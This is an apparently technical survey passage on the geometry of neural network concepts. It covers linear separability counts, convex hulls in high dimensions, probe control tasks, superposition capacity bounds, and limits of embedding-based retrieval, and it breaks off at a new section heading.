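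In the first network for the corner example, the boundaries of the first-layer neurons are the diagonals x + y = 0 and x − y = 0, which divide the plane into four wedges. The second-layer neurons switch where s = 2, which is a straight line within each wedge but bends at each diagonal. Together these boundaries cut the square ring into eight trapezoids. Black, Sharkey and colleagues describe the same bending in larger networks, where a later neuron's boundary can bend wherever it crosses an earlier neuron's boundary.

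Two photographs can therefore activate a deep neuron even if their pixel-by-pixel average does not, which is impossible for a neuron in the first layer. Listing all the polytopes in a deep neuron's region is rarely practical, because their number grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Black and colleagues instead grouped inputs to the language model GPT-2 and an image model by their activation patterns, and found groups with a single meaning. But many directions in the same activation spaces also had a single meaning, so these results do not show that polytopes are better than directions for interpreting networks.

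## Telling a represented concept from one that is merely separable

The existence of a neuron that separates a concept's examples from other inputs can be very weak evidence that a network represents the concept. Suppose a researcher tosses a coin for each of 500 inputs to decide whether it belongs to a made-up concept. In a 768-dimensional activation space, there is always a neuron that separates heads from tails, unless the points are specially aligned. The strength of the evidence depends on the number of examples, the number of dimensions and how the examples are spread out.

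### Counting separable labelings

In 1965, Thomas Cover published an exact count, L(N, d), of the ways a single neuron can label N points in d dimensions "active" or "inactive". The count applies to points in general position, which means that no hyperplane passes through more than d of them. In the plane, for example, no three may lie on a line.

Adding a point p extends each old labeling in one or two ways. A labeling extends in two ways if one neuron that produces it is active at p and another is inactive. Some weighted average of these two neurons has a score of zero at p and keeps every old label. Conversely, a boundary that passes through p and no old point can shift slightly to either side of p without changing the old labels. So the labelings that extend in two ways are exactly those that a boundary through p can produce.

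To count these, project each old point along its line to p onto a flat screen with d − 1 dimensions, and swap the label of every point that lies behind p. Boundaries through p become ordinary boundaries on the screen, so there are L(N, d − 1) of these labelings. Therefore

L(N + 1, d) = L(N, d) + L(N, d − 1)

A single point has two labelings, and in zero dimensions a neuron has only its bias, so it is active everywhere or nowhere. Starting from these values, the solution is

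L(N, d) = 2 × [B(N − 1, 0) + B(N − 1, 1) + … + B(N − 1, d)]

where B(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k objects out of m.

For the corners of a square, this formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14. For the eight points of the corner example, it gives 58 of 256 labelings. For the eight corners of a cube, it gives 128, but a neuron can produce only 104, because each face has four corners in one plane and such alignments can only reduce the count.

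Dividing L(N, d) by 2ᴺ gives the share of all labelings that a neuron can produce. This equals the probability of getting at most d heads in N − 1 coin tosses. With 768 dimensions, the shares are:

| Points | Share of labelings one neuron can produce |
|---|---|
| up to 769 | 100% |
| 1,400 | 99.99% |
| 1,538 | 50% |
| 1,700 | 0.004% |

The value for 1,538 points is exact, because 1,537 tosses are equally likely to give at most 768 heads or at least 769. A neuron with 768 weights and a bias can thus reproduce almost any labels when there are slightly fewer than two examples per adjustable number, and almost none when there are slightly more.

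If one neuron separates 10,000 examples, half of them in the concept, chance is therefore an implausible explanation. The neuron may still be responding to some other property that coincides with the labels. Cover's count also treats all labelings alike, and most of them divide the points roughly in half. A concept with only a few examples is much easier to separate.

### Empty convex hulls

The test for several neurons is even easier to pass. A separating unit exists whenever the concept's convex hull contains only points that belong to the concept, and in high dimensions the hull of a realistic sample contains almost no other points. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) use a theorem by Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi. For points drawn uniformly at random from a d-dimensional ball, the chance that a new point falls in the hull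 of N others tends to zero as d grows if N stays below 2^(d/2)/d. This limit is about 11 trillion for 100 dimensions and 5 × 10¹¹² for 768.

This follows from comparing volumes, as Grechuk, Gorban and Tyukin (2020) do in a related proof in *General stochastic separation theorems with optimal bounds*. Let the ball have radius 1 and its centre at the origin, and let x be the new point and y an old one. Then x·x is greater than x·y unless x lies in the smaller ball whose diameter is the segment from the origin to y. If x is outside all these smaller balls, a neuron with weights x can be active at x and inactive at every old point, so x is outside their hull. Each smaller ball has a radius of at most 1/2, so in d dimensions it fills at most 1/2^d of the large one. The chance that x falls in the hull of the N old points is therefore at most N/2^d. For a billion old points in 100 dimensions, that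 is less than 1 in 10²¹.

Real activations behave similarly. Balestriero and colleagues randomly selected some of an image network's 512 activations and used them to check how many of 100,000 ImageNet test pictures fell in the hull of a million training pictures. The share was 90 percent with 10 activations, 26 percent with 20 and 1 percent with 30. Adding activations can only move points out of the hull, so the share with all 512 would be 1 percent or less.

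If no point in a dataset lies in the hull of the others, every subset passes the test for units, even a random one. The unit may need one neuron for each excluded point, which amounts to memorizing the data. The number of neurons is therefore better evidence of representation than the existence of a unit. If one neuron can produce at most L(N, d) labelings of N points in d dimensions, units of m neurons can produce at most L(N, d)ᵐ, because each combines m such labelings. For 100,000 points in 768 dimensions, L is about 2⁶⁴⁹⁴, so units of 15 neurons can produce fewer than one in 2²⁵⁰⁰ of all labelings. Separating a large, balanced concept with three neurons is therefore informative, but separating it with thousands may not be.

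Empty hulls also weaken a guarantee about new examples. A unit that is active on all known examples of a concept is active throughout their hull, but new examples will almost always fall outside it. The unit may still be active on them. Balestriero and colleagues point out that successful networks routinely classify inputs outside the hull of their training data, and they reject hull membership as a measure of generalization.

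### Separating one point from millions

A single neuron can separate a point from a finite set exactly when the point lies outside the set's convex hull. The stochastic separation theorems estimate how likely this is for large random samples. Gorban and Tyukin (2017), in *Stochastic Separation Theorems*, developed them to correct an AI system without retraining it. An added neuron detects the one situation in which the system made an error, and a new rule overrides the system's output in that situation.

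In the simplest version, M points are independent and uniformly distributed in the unit ball in n dimensions. Choose any r between 0 and 1, and let ρ = √(1 − r²). With probability greater than 1 − ϑ, every point has its own neuron that separates it from all the others, provided that

M² × (rⁿ + ρⁿ/2) < ϑ

The neuron for a point x has its weights in the direction of x and its boundary at distance r from the centre. It fails to separate x from the other points if x lies within distance r of the centre, which has probability rⁿ, or if another point lies beyond the boundary, which has probability at most ρⁿ/2 for each other point. Both probabilities become tiny in high dimensions, where most of a ball's volume lies near its surface and most directions are almost perpendicular. With n = 100, r = 1/√2 and ϑ = 0.01, the formula allows about 2.7 million points. This is a low estimate, since the argument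 with smaller balls allows about 10¹⁴ for the same case.

Gorban and Tyukin show that two neurons together can separate a random point in 100 dimensions from 7 × 10¹⁶ others, far more than one neuron can, with a failure probability below 5 in a billion. The first neuron excludes all but at most 99 of the others. By Cover's count, the second can then exclude those, as long as they are in general position.

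Gorban and Tyukin also cover points whose coordinates are independent, bounded and sufficiently variable. The number of points guaranteed to be separable again grows exponentially with the dimension n, but many more dimensions are required for the guarantee than for separation in practice. For 1,000 points drawn uniformly from a cube, the formula guarantees separation with 99 percent probability only from about 5,600 dimensions. The simulations in *High-dimensional brain* (Tyukin, Gorban and colleagues, 2017) needed only about 20 to separate nearly every one of 1,000 such points from the rest.

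Instead of assuming that the points are independent, Grechuk and colleagues require that the data have no distant outliers and that no small region contains a large share of the probability. The second condition is permissive. In 100 dimensions, a point's probability density may be up to 3.1 trillion times the uniform density, and one neuron can still separate the point from any fixed set of 828,180 points in the ball with 99 percent probability. But tight clusters can violate this condition, and a concept whose examples resemble each other may well form such a cluster.

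### Neurons selective for one person

Neuroscientists have recorded neurons in the human brain that respond to one particular person, such as the actress Jennifer Aniston. According to *The unreasonable effectiveness of small neural ensembles in high-dimensional brain* (Gorban, Makarov and Tyukin, 2018), an ideal neuron of this kind, called a concept cell, is selective and invariant. Selective means that it reacts to a single concept, and invariant means that it reacts to different pictures of that concept, to its name and even when someone imagines it.

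Tyukin and colleagues argue that high dimension explains such selective cells. A neuron in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, receives signals from many other neurons, so each stimulus is a point in a high-dimensional space. The separation theorems imply that a neuron whose weights point towards one stimulus will be silent for nearly all others. They add a simple learning rule that turns the weights towards a stimulus that keeps activating the neuron, and conclude that basic kinds of memory need no special organization among the neurons.

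This explains selectivity for a single stimulus much better than it explains a concept cell, because a person can appear in countless different pictures. Tyukin and colleagues consider groups of stimuli by pointing the weights at the group's average. If the m stimuli are unrelated vectors of length 1, each scores only about 1/√m in that direction. The highest score among M unrelated background stimuli in n dimensions is about √(2 ln M / n). The neuron can therefore separate the group from the background only if n exceeds roughly 2m ln M, which grows in proportion to the size of the group. Against 1,000 background stimuli, Tyukin and colleagues needed about 120 dimensions for two stimuli and more than 400 for five, with thresholds that they say were not optimal. By the rough formula, separating 1,000 unrelated pictures from a million others would take about 28,000 dimensions.

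Even then, the neuron would have memorized a list, because a new picture unrelated to the first 1,000 would score about zero, like any background picture. Now suppose all the pictures of the person share a component, so that the cosine of the angle between any two is 0.25. The average of many pictures then points along the shared component, and a new picture scores about √0.25 = 0.5. In 200 dimensions, the highest of 1,000 unrelated background scores is only about 0.26, so the neuron recognizes the new picture too.

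High dimension thus keeps a unit from responding to unrelated stimuli, but the unit responds to new pictures of the same person because those pictures are similar. The theorems don't explain this similarity, which has to come from earlier processing. Gorban and colleagues include that processing in their model as a preliminary stage. Background stimuli may be correlated too. Pictures of other actresses probably share some of the same component, and adding dimensions does not shrink the scores this produces. High dimension alone also doesn't appear to make real image classes easy to separate. Wei and colleagues searched an untrained vision transformer and found no separable class before the first activation function, though their search may have missed some.

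### Checks on a separable concept

The obvious check is to test the neuron on examples that were not used to find it. If the labels were assigned by coin toss, accuracy on these held-out examples will be about 50 percent, even if the neuron separated the original examples perfectly. But held-out examples often share features with the originals, so a neuron or probe can succeed on them by memorizing those features.

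Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this effect in ELMo, an early language model. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech from ELMo's activations. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn such tags only by identifying the word and memorizing its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the true tags minus the accuracy on the random ones:

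| Probe | True tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe's high accuracy is weak evidence that the representation encodes grammar, because the probe learns arbitrary tags nearly as well. Controls can also change how layers compare. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6 percent) than on its first, but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's accuracy advantage may come from making individual words easier to identify.

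Low selectivity has more than one explanation, however. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that a prompting-based probe reached 74 percent on random tags, although other tests suggested that this probe learned little by itself. The paper questions the assumption that a representation cannot encode random labels. If each word has its own point in a 768-dimensional activation space and the points are in general position, a linear boundary can reproduce any two-way labeling of up to 769 words, according to Cover's count. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels given the activations, which penalizes complicated probes.

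The control should test for the shortcut that a probe is likely to use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying in a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning leads to success on a task. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognizing a state's position. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the true labels within each position. All 50 main probes beat the second control. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, their average advantage was 0.284 in the language model Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so these probes detect more than position.

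Margins are another way to compare a concept's true labels with random ones. Suppose we have N perpendicular vectors of length 1 and label half of them as the concept. The widest margin is 1/√N, which is 0.1 for 100 examples and 0.05 for 400. If the concept differs from the other examples by a fixed amount in some direction, the margin doesn't have to shrink as examples are added. Margins depend on the coordinates, so a comparison of true and shuffled labels needs to use the same activations for both.

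The dimension in these calculations may be much smaller than the number of neurons in the layer. If 768 activations always lie in a 50-dimensional flat subspace, one neuron can produce half of all labelings of only 102 points in general position, instead of 1,538. Grechuk and colleagues recommend using the data's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of ways the data can vary. For convex hulls, though, Balestriero and colleagues found that the relevant dimension is that of the smallest flat subspace containing the data. Points on a circle vary in only one way, but none of them lies in the hull of the others. Real activations rarely lie exactly in a smaller flat subspace, and tiny variations outside it may allow perfect separation with a very narrow margin, so it makes sense to consider dimension and margin together.

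### Testing whether the network uses the direction

A concept can pass all these checks even if the network doesn't use it, as *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) points out. Researchers commonly test for use by deleting the direction a probe found and measuring how much worse the model performs. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, shows why this test can indicate that a network uses a concept when it doesn't, or fail to detect use when it does.

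Suppose a layer stores a yes-or-no value y twice, as the activations (y, y), and a probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, y), and a new probe can still read y perfectly. If the rest of the network uses the first copy, its performance drops sharply even though y is still available. If it uses the second, its performance doesn't change even though it depends on y. Neither result shows whether the network depends on y, because the deletion did not remove y from the layer.

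Jiang found this in trained models. In a small transformer that tracked how deeply brackets were nested, deleting the probe's direction reduced task accuracy by close to a third, but a newly trained probe still read the depth with 100 percent accuracy. Jiang therefore deleted one direction after another until no linear probe did better than chance, and compared the effect with deleting the same number of random directions. In two pretrained models, these deletions reduced accuracy by 71 and 89 percent in relative terms, while the random deletions reduced it by less than 3 percent. In every pretrained model, a probe could read the variable best several blocks after the layer where deletion did the most damage.

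The method removes only information that a linear probe can find, and Jiang used models with at most a few hundred million parameters on simple tasks. Still, training a second probe after a deletion takes little compute and shows whether the deletion worked.

### Probes for exclusive-or

Linear probes on language models sometimes find combinations of features that seem useless to the model. The forum post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* describes experiments on Llama-2-13B with statements such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada". Half the statements contained "not", and each began with "Alice:" or "Bob:". A probe trained to detect whether a statement contained "not" or began with "Alice:", but not both, was right on nearly all held-out statements. The same happened with other arbitrary pairs, such as whether the text contained "true" or "false" and whether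 it ended in "banana" or "shed".

The activations had 5,120 dimensions and there were about 2,400 training statements, so by Cover's count a neuron could fit any labels if the points were in general position. Fitting the training data is therefore no evidence that the network represents the concept, and only the held-out accuracy needs explaining.

Exclusive-or is impossible for a neuron when the four combinations of two features form a parallelogram. But a small deviation from a parallelogram can be enough. Let a and b be 1 or 0 depending on whether each feature is present, and suppose the activations are

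h = h₀ + a·u + b·v + ab·s

where u and v are the features' usual directions and s is an extra shift when both are present. If none of u, v and s is a weighted sum of the other two, there are weights w with w·u = 1, w·v = 1 and w·s = −2. Apart from a constant, the neuron's score is then a + b − 2ab, which is 1 when exactly one feature is present and 0 otherwise.

A commenter on the post suggests that such a shift could arise because the same parts of the network help to compute both features, so each is represented slightly differently when the other is present. The shift would not require the network to compute the exclusive-or for its own sake. This explanation fits the post's finding that activations vary much less along the exclusive-or than along the original features, since a small s gives a narrow margin.

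Later results in the comments are mixed. A probe for the exclusive-or of two features is right for three of the four combinations if it only detects "at least one feature", so the baseline accuracy is 75 percent. One reader, using another model and product reviews, got over 90 percent for each feature but no more than 75 percent for their exclusive-or. In the small model Pythia-70m, readers exceeded 75 percent only in the last layer at one stage of training. With Llama's weights shuffled, the probe no longer beat the baseline, so high dimension and random layers are not enough to explain the original result. Some combinations may also be useful, and one commenter suggests that the model could handle negation by combining features with "not". The experiments are informal and cover few models, so they do not show that language models represent every exclusive-or.

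Where these combinations are readable, they make probes less reliable. Suppose researchers train a probe for feature a on data in which b is always absent. On that data, a and "a exclusive-or b" have identical labels, so the probe may use both. When b is present, their labels are opposite. If the two signals are equally strong, they cancel and accuracy falls to 50 percent. In the post, a probe for truth trained on "Alice:" statements worked on "Bob:" statements, but a probe trained on statements without "not" worked less well on statements with "not". Training data should therefore vary in features that seem irrelevant to the concept.

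### From selectivity to having a concept

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, holds that part of a network represents a concept only if the part is active for instances of the concept, and removing or changing it removes or changes the concept's role in the network's predictions. These conditions resemble Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conditions of information and use.

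Freiesleben accepts that networks may learn human concepts but argues that there is only weak evidence for them in single neurons or channels (neurons that share weights across an image). Much of that evidence comes from network dissection, a method that compares where a channel is active with where people see a concept in an image. Even the best examples had an overlap (intersection over union) of only about 30 percent, and the threshold for a match was 4 percent. In one network, up to 37 channels matched "airplane". Removing the channels that mattered to a class reduced performance on that class by about 8 percent on average, though by 50 percent in one case. Freiesleben also cites experiments in which training a network's neurons to be less selective sometimes improved its performance.

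This is a good argument against equating one neuron with one concept, but a weaker one against equating a group of neurons with a concept. In a unit, a neuron that matches the concept poorly by itself may supply an essential boundary. Removing neurons can also do little harm because others carry the same information, as in Jiang's example with two copies. Freiesleben expects that removing all 37 airplane channels would do little harm, but this is a guess that an experiment could test.

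Räz (2023) argues in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* that the limited examples researchers use to identify a concept don't settle its meaning, even if a unit matches all of them. A concept has a meaning as well as a set of instances. Having the concept "cat", for example, includes representing some of its relations to other concepts, such as that cats are animals and usually have fur. Where people see a plane, a network may be detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made the same point about translating an unknown language. Choosing the best label from a fixed list doesn't solve this problem, because the right label may not be on the list.

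High dimension makes the problem worse, since many boundaries can fit the same examples but classify new ones differently. More varied examples can rule out specific alternatives. Pictures of planes without shiny tubes, and of shiny tubes that aren't planes, would test the rival description. Räz suggests building synthetic datasets that label parts and textures as well as whole objects, and combining methods with different weaknesses. Agreement between methods is more convincing when they are independent. A linear probe and a concept vector computed from the same pictures are not independent, because both are based on a separating hyperplane and can rely on the same accidental feature.

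Räz is more optimistic than Freiesleben about what networks learn. A network trained only to recognize scenes such as hangars and airfields also developed detectors for airplanes, which Räz takes as evidence that networks can learn relations between concepts. Räz accepts that representations are often spread over many neurons, so Räz and Freiesleben agree that a selective neuron need not be where a concept is stored. Having a concept, in Räz's sense, comes in degrees. A unit that detects airplanes and helps the network recognize hangars captures one relation between the two, even if nothing in the network represents the fact that airplanes fly.

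## Fitting many concepts into one layer

A layer usually has to represent many concepts at once, each with its own boundary in the same activation space. A layer of 768 neurons has room for 768 perpendicular directions, but a language model probably has to represent far more features, which are properties of the input, such as whether a text mentions cats. A layer can store more features than it has neurons by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. This is called superposition, and it works because any one input has few of the features.

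Three features, for example, fit in a plane. Let a₁, a₂ and a₃ be vectors of length 1 at angles of 120 degrees to each other, and let the activation x be the sum of the vectors of the features present. Then a₁·x is 1 if only feature 1 is present, 0.5 if one other feature is present too, and 0 or less if feature 1 is absent. The neuron max(0, a₁·x − 0.25) therefore detects feature 1, and similar neurons detect the other two. But if all three features are present, their vectors add up to zero, which is also the activation when none is present, so nothing computed from x can tell these two cases apart.

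### Storing features and reading them

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that researchers often treat as equivalent:

- **Linear storage:** the activation is x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ, where zᵢ is the value of feature i and aᵢ is its storage vector.
- **Linear reading:** each feature has a probe vector bᵢ, and bᵢ·x is always within some error ε of zᵢ.

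Features can meet the first condition without meeting the second. One example has five storage vectors of length 1 in the plane, spaced 72 degrees apart, with at most two features present at a time. The 16 combinations give 16 different points, so a lookup table could recover the features. But a₂ + a₅ equals 0.618a₁, which lies between 0 (no features) and a₁ (only feature 1). Feature 2 is absent at both ends of this segment and present in the middle, so no neuron can detect it. By symmetry, the same is true of the other four features.

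Suppose at most k of m features are present in any input. Classical results on compressed sensing, the recovery of sparse signals from few measurements, show that a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k) is enough if the features may be read nonlinearly. One nonlinear method finds, among all feature values that would produce the activation, those with the smallest sum of absolute values. Garg and colleagues prove that when both storage and reading are linear, order k² log m dimensions are enough and order (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary.

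To prove that k² log m is enough, they give each feature a random vector with entries of ±1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions, and use the same vector to read it. The reading for feature i is then its own value plus some interference, aᵢ·aⱼ times the value of each other feature j. If all these dot products are smaller than ε/k, the interference adds up to less than ε. A given pair breaks this limit with probability at most 2 exp(−dε²/2k²), and there are fewer than m²/2 pairs, so suitable vectors exist once

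d ≥ 4k² ln(m)/ε²

For a million features with at most ten present and an error of 1/2, this bound gives about 22,100 dimensions. k² ln(m) alone gives only 1,382 because it omits the factor 4/ε², which is 16 here. Such bounds are good for comparing growth rates but can be far off as estimates of a layer's capacity.

The guarantee holds even for the worst combination of ten features. For a random combination, the interference partly cancels and has a typical size of √(k/d). By a rough estimate, 1,400 dimensions are enough to read all million features correctly on more than 99 percent of such inputs, with a threshold of 1/2. In 768 dimensions, about six absent features would cross the threshold on a typical input.

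The proof of the lower bound uses the table of all dot products bᵢ·aⱼ. Its diagonal entries are close to 1, and its rank (the number of dimensions its rows span) is at most d. Noga Alon proved that such a table must have a high rank if all its other entries are small. So if d is too low, every group of m/(4k + 1) features (about 24,400 in the example) includes a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. Turán's theorem on graphs then implies that there are enough interfering pairs for some probe to have at least 2k features interfering with it. At least k of these push the probe's reading in the same direction, so an input with k of those features and no others makes the reading wrong by more than ε.

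This argument takes more than counting nearly perpendicular directions, because a feature's storage and probe vectors can differ. Suppose we add the same long vector to every storage vector and another to every probe vector, with the two added vectors nearly perpendicular to each other and to all the original vectors. All storage vectors then point in almost the same direction, and so do all probe vectors, but each probe still responds mainly to its own feature. So the angle between two storage vectors doesn't determine whether a neuron can separate the features. Garg and colleagues suggest that this is why a sparse autoencoder may have different encoder and decoder weights for the same feature. If all the vectors have length close to 1 and the error is small, a feature's storage and probe vectors must nearly coincide.

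Adding a bias and an activation function does not change the lower bound's rate of growth when features are either present or absent and k is below √m. If each probe is scaled so that bᵢ·aᵢ = 1, the neuron's threshold must be below 1, because feature i alone has to activate it. If k other features each add more than 1/k, together they activate the neuron even though feature i is absent. The number of neurons in the next layer separately limits how many features that layer can read. If it has 1,000 neurons and each reads one feature, the layer reads only 1,000 features, however many the previous layer stores.

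These bounds take the list of features as given. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, ask whether the activations determine that list. They assume that each activation is a sum of at most K out of M feature vectors, that the features present can be recovered from it, and that the inputs cover every combination richly enough. Under these assumptions, no other list can describe every activation exactly with fewer than K features per activation, and any shorter list needs at least 2K features for some input. For example, if one word means "tree beside a sidewalk", describing a lone tree with it takes a second word to remove the sidewalk.

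Peng and colleagues also prove that a sparse dictionary too small to hold all the features should still recover the most common ones if its sparsity is right. They tested this by training sparse autoencoders on two text-embedding models. About 70 percent of the features found with 4,096 neurons had matches in all five larger autoencoders, which had up to 131,072 neurons. Autoencoders trained on different kinds of text shared between 26 and 59 percent of their features. These results support the theory, but a match shows only that a feature is reproducible, not that it corresponds to a human concept.

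### Sign-rank

Now suppose a network can place each item anywhere, not just at a sum of feature vectors. A table can record which concepts apply to which items, with a row for each concept, a column for each item, and a plus where the concept applies or a minus where it doesn't. The table's sign-rank is the smallest number of dimensions in which each item can be a point and each concept a half-space whose boundary passes through the origin, with every item on the correct side of every boundary. Giving each boundary a bias lowers this number by at most one.

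Sign-rank became prominent in a debate about search. An embedding-based search system turns each document and each query into a vector and returns the documents whose vectors have the highest dot products with the query's. A query therefore works like a neuron that must separate the relevant documents from all others. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) points out that for any fixed number of dimensions, there are tables of which documents are relevant to which queries that no vectors can reproduce.

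They based their argument on sign-rank in the first version of their paper, but in the latest version they accept that this gives only a weak limit. If every group of k documents is the correct answer to some query, the sign-rank depends on k and not on the number of documents. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) gives its value as 2k + 1 when there are at least 3k + 1 documents. For pairs (k = 2), that is five dimensions, or four with a bias.

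A simple construction shows why four are enough. Number the documents 1, 2, 3 and so on, and place document t at the point (t, t², t³, t⁴). To retrieve documents r and s, use the score

1/2 − (t − r)²(t − s)²

Multiplying this out gives a weighted sum of the four coordinates plus a constant, so the points with a positive score form a half-space. Documents r and s score 1/2, and every other document scores at most −1/2. This works for any number of documents, but document 1,000 already has a coordinate of a trillion. Once all vectors are scaled to length 1, the gaps between scores are so small that slight rounding would mix up the results.

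A practical system therefore needs a margin. Bangachev and colleagues show that the best possible margin for vectors of length 1 is roughly 1/(2√k). They also show that, for n documents, order k log(n/k) dimensions are necessary and sufficient to get within a constant factor of that margin. For fixed k, the number of dimensions needed therefore grows only logarithmically with the number of documents.

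Because a dot product is symmetric, points and half-spaces can trade places. The documents can stand for features and the queries for inputs that each have k features. The result then also covers linear reading when the network can place each combination of features wherever it likes. This leads to the following comparison, with natural logarithms and all unknown constants left out:

| Storage | Reading | Growth in dimensions | k = 10, m = 1,000,000 |
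|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Any method | k log(m/k) | 115 |
| Any arrangement | Linear, with a wide margin | k log(m/k) | 115 |
| Linear | Linear | from (k²/log k) log(m/k) to k² log m | 500 to 1,382 |

Either requirement alone takes a number of dimensions roughly proportional to k. Imposing both makes the number grow almost as k².

### The LIMIT test

Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT to test real search models on many combinations of documents. It has 50,000 short documents, each listing things a made-up person likes, and 1,000 queries such as "Who likes quokkas?" Each query has two correct documents, both from the same set of 46. That set can form 1,035 pairs, so the 1,000 queries use nearly every pair. A small version of the dataset contains only these 46 documents.

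The table gives recall, the percentage of correct documents among the top results:

| Method | Full, top 2 | Full, top 100 | Small, top 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptriever, 4,096 dimensions | 3.0 | 18.9 | 54.3 |
| Gemini Embedding, 3,072 dimensions | 1.6 | 10.0 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3 Embedding, 4,096 dimensions | 0.8 | 4.8 | 19.0 |
| ModernColBERT, several vectors per document | 23.1 | 54.8 | 83.5 |
| BM25, keyword matching | 85.7 | 93.6 | 97.8 |

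Keyword matching does well because the queries and documents use the same words. When Weller and colleagues replaced these words with synonyms in the small version, BM25's performance fell by more than 89 percent, to below that of most single-vector models.

The number of dimensions is not the main reason for the low scores. When Weller and colleagues let an optimizer adjust the vectors directly, 12 dimensions were enough for the small version. They also looked for the largest collection in which the optimizer could make every pair retrievable. They tested up to 45 dimensions and extrapolated to a limit of about 4 million documents for 1,024 dimensions. In theory, five dimensions are enough for any number of documents, but with five their optimizer failed at around 14 documents. The extrapolated limit therefore reflects the training method more than the geometry. Bangachev and colleagues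 succeeded in far fewer dimensions with a different training objective.

In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) took real document vectors and, for each query, used a variant of the support vector machine to search for a vector that ranks the correct documents first. On nearly all of 20 datasets, including LIMIT, the vectors they found gave a recall of at least 95 percent, even with a small model whose vectors have 768 dimensions. The vectors that trained models produced for new queries rarely reached 50 percent. After training on LIMIT, a Qwen3 model answered its training queries perfectly but had a recall of only 6.8 percent on new ones, although the correct documents came from the same set of 46.

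The high upper limit is little evidence of what the model has learned, since in 768 dimensions a half-space can probably separate even two randomly chosen documents from thousands of others. Wikum and colleagues also construct a search task that a small network with one hidden layer can solve perfectly but that is hard to learn. They prove that a learner that sees only averages over the training data, a common model of gradient-based training, needs exponentially many averages to do better than chance. The task is based on parity, so changing one keyword can change the correct answer completely.

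### Tokens that can never come first

The output layer of a language model has a weight vector wᵢ, and often a bias bᵢ, for each token in its vocabulary. It gives each token the score wᵢ·h + bᵢ, where h is the final activation vector, and the token with the highest score is the most likely next token. Without biases, a token whose weight vector lies inside the convex hull of the others can never score highest. Its weight vector is a weighted average of the others, so its score is the same average of their scores and can't exceed the highest of them. Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020) proved this in *Stolen Probability* and concluded that some words can't get a high probability in any context.

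For example, suppose four tokens have weight vectors at the corners (±1, ±1) and a fifth has its weight vector at the origin. Without biases, the fifth token always scores 0, while the best corner token scores |h₁| + |h₂|. If only the fifth token has a bias, equal to 1, it scores highest whenever |h₁| + |h₂| is less than 1. In general, a token can never be the sole winner if and only if some weighted average of the other tokens' weight vectors equals its own and the same weighted average of their biases is at least its own bias.

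Demeter and colleagues looked for such tokens in small language models with 50 to 200 dimensions. In the smallest model, they recorded the highest probability each word reached on the training text. These peaks averaged 0.004 percent for the top 500 words they classed as inside the hull and 44.3 percent for the top 500 others. Their method was approximate, and they tuned it to class at least 1,000 words as inside, so the thousands of words it found are not a reliable count.

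Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, replaced this method with an exact linear program that includes the biases. They checked 150 public models and found that 13 had tokens that can never be the top prediction. All 13 were translation models from one collection. The seven language models, which included BERT and GPT-2, had no such tokens. All but two of the affected tokens were single characters or garbled text. One of the two was "erecti", a fragment from rare medical words that the model can also spell with other tokens.

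High-dimensional points rarely lie inside the convex hull of the others, which helps to explain this result. For 10,000 tokens with random weights, Grivas and colleagues do not expect any token to be impossible to rank first above about 30 dimensions, and the models they checked had at least 256. But their test shows only that some activation vector would put a token first. As with search queries, the rest of the network may never produce that vector.

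### Counting groups of neurons

If each concept has its own neuron, a million concepts take a million neurons. Units of several neurons can reduce this number, because different units can share neurons. Zhang and colleagues count how many concepts are possible if each has its own group of at most k neurons out of d. With B(d, j) again for the number of ways to choose j neurons out of d, the limit is

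B(d, 1) + B(d, 2) + … + B(d, k)

A layer of 100 neurons has 100 + 4,950 = 5,050 groups of at most two neurons, and 166,750 groups of at most three. A million concepts require at least 1,414 neurons in groups of at most two. The number of groups limits the number of concepts when separation must be exact, because two different concepts can't share a group, just as they can't share a neuron.

A layer may not reach this limit, because different groups may have the same region. Suppose the data lie on a line and the 100 neurons are active above 1, above 2, and so on up to 100. Any two neurons are both active exactly where the one with the higher threshold is active, so the 5,050 groups have only 100 different regions. Other groups may have regions that contain no data, and a region that contains data may not match a concept. In a Top-K autoencoder, at most K neurons are active for any input,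 so the neurons in a group larger than K are never all active together, however many neurons the autoencoder has.

Groups also interfere when several concepts occur together. Suppose a million concepts share 1,414 neurons in this way, and an input has ten concepts whose groups are ten pairs with no neurons in common. All 20 neurons must then be active. They form 20 single-neuron groups and 190 pairs, and almost all of these 210 groups belong to some concept, so the layer would also signal about 200 concepts that are absent from the input.

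## Measuring whether concepts in trained networks are convex

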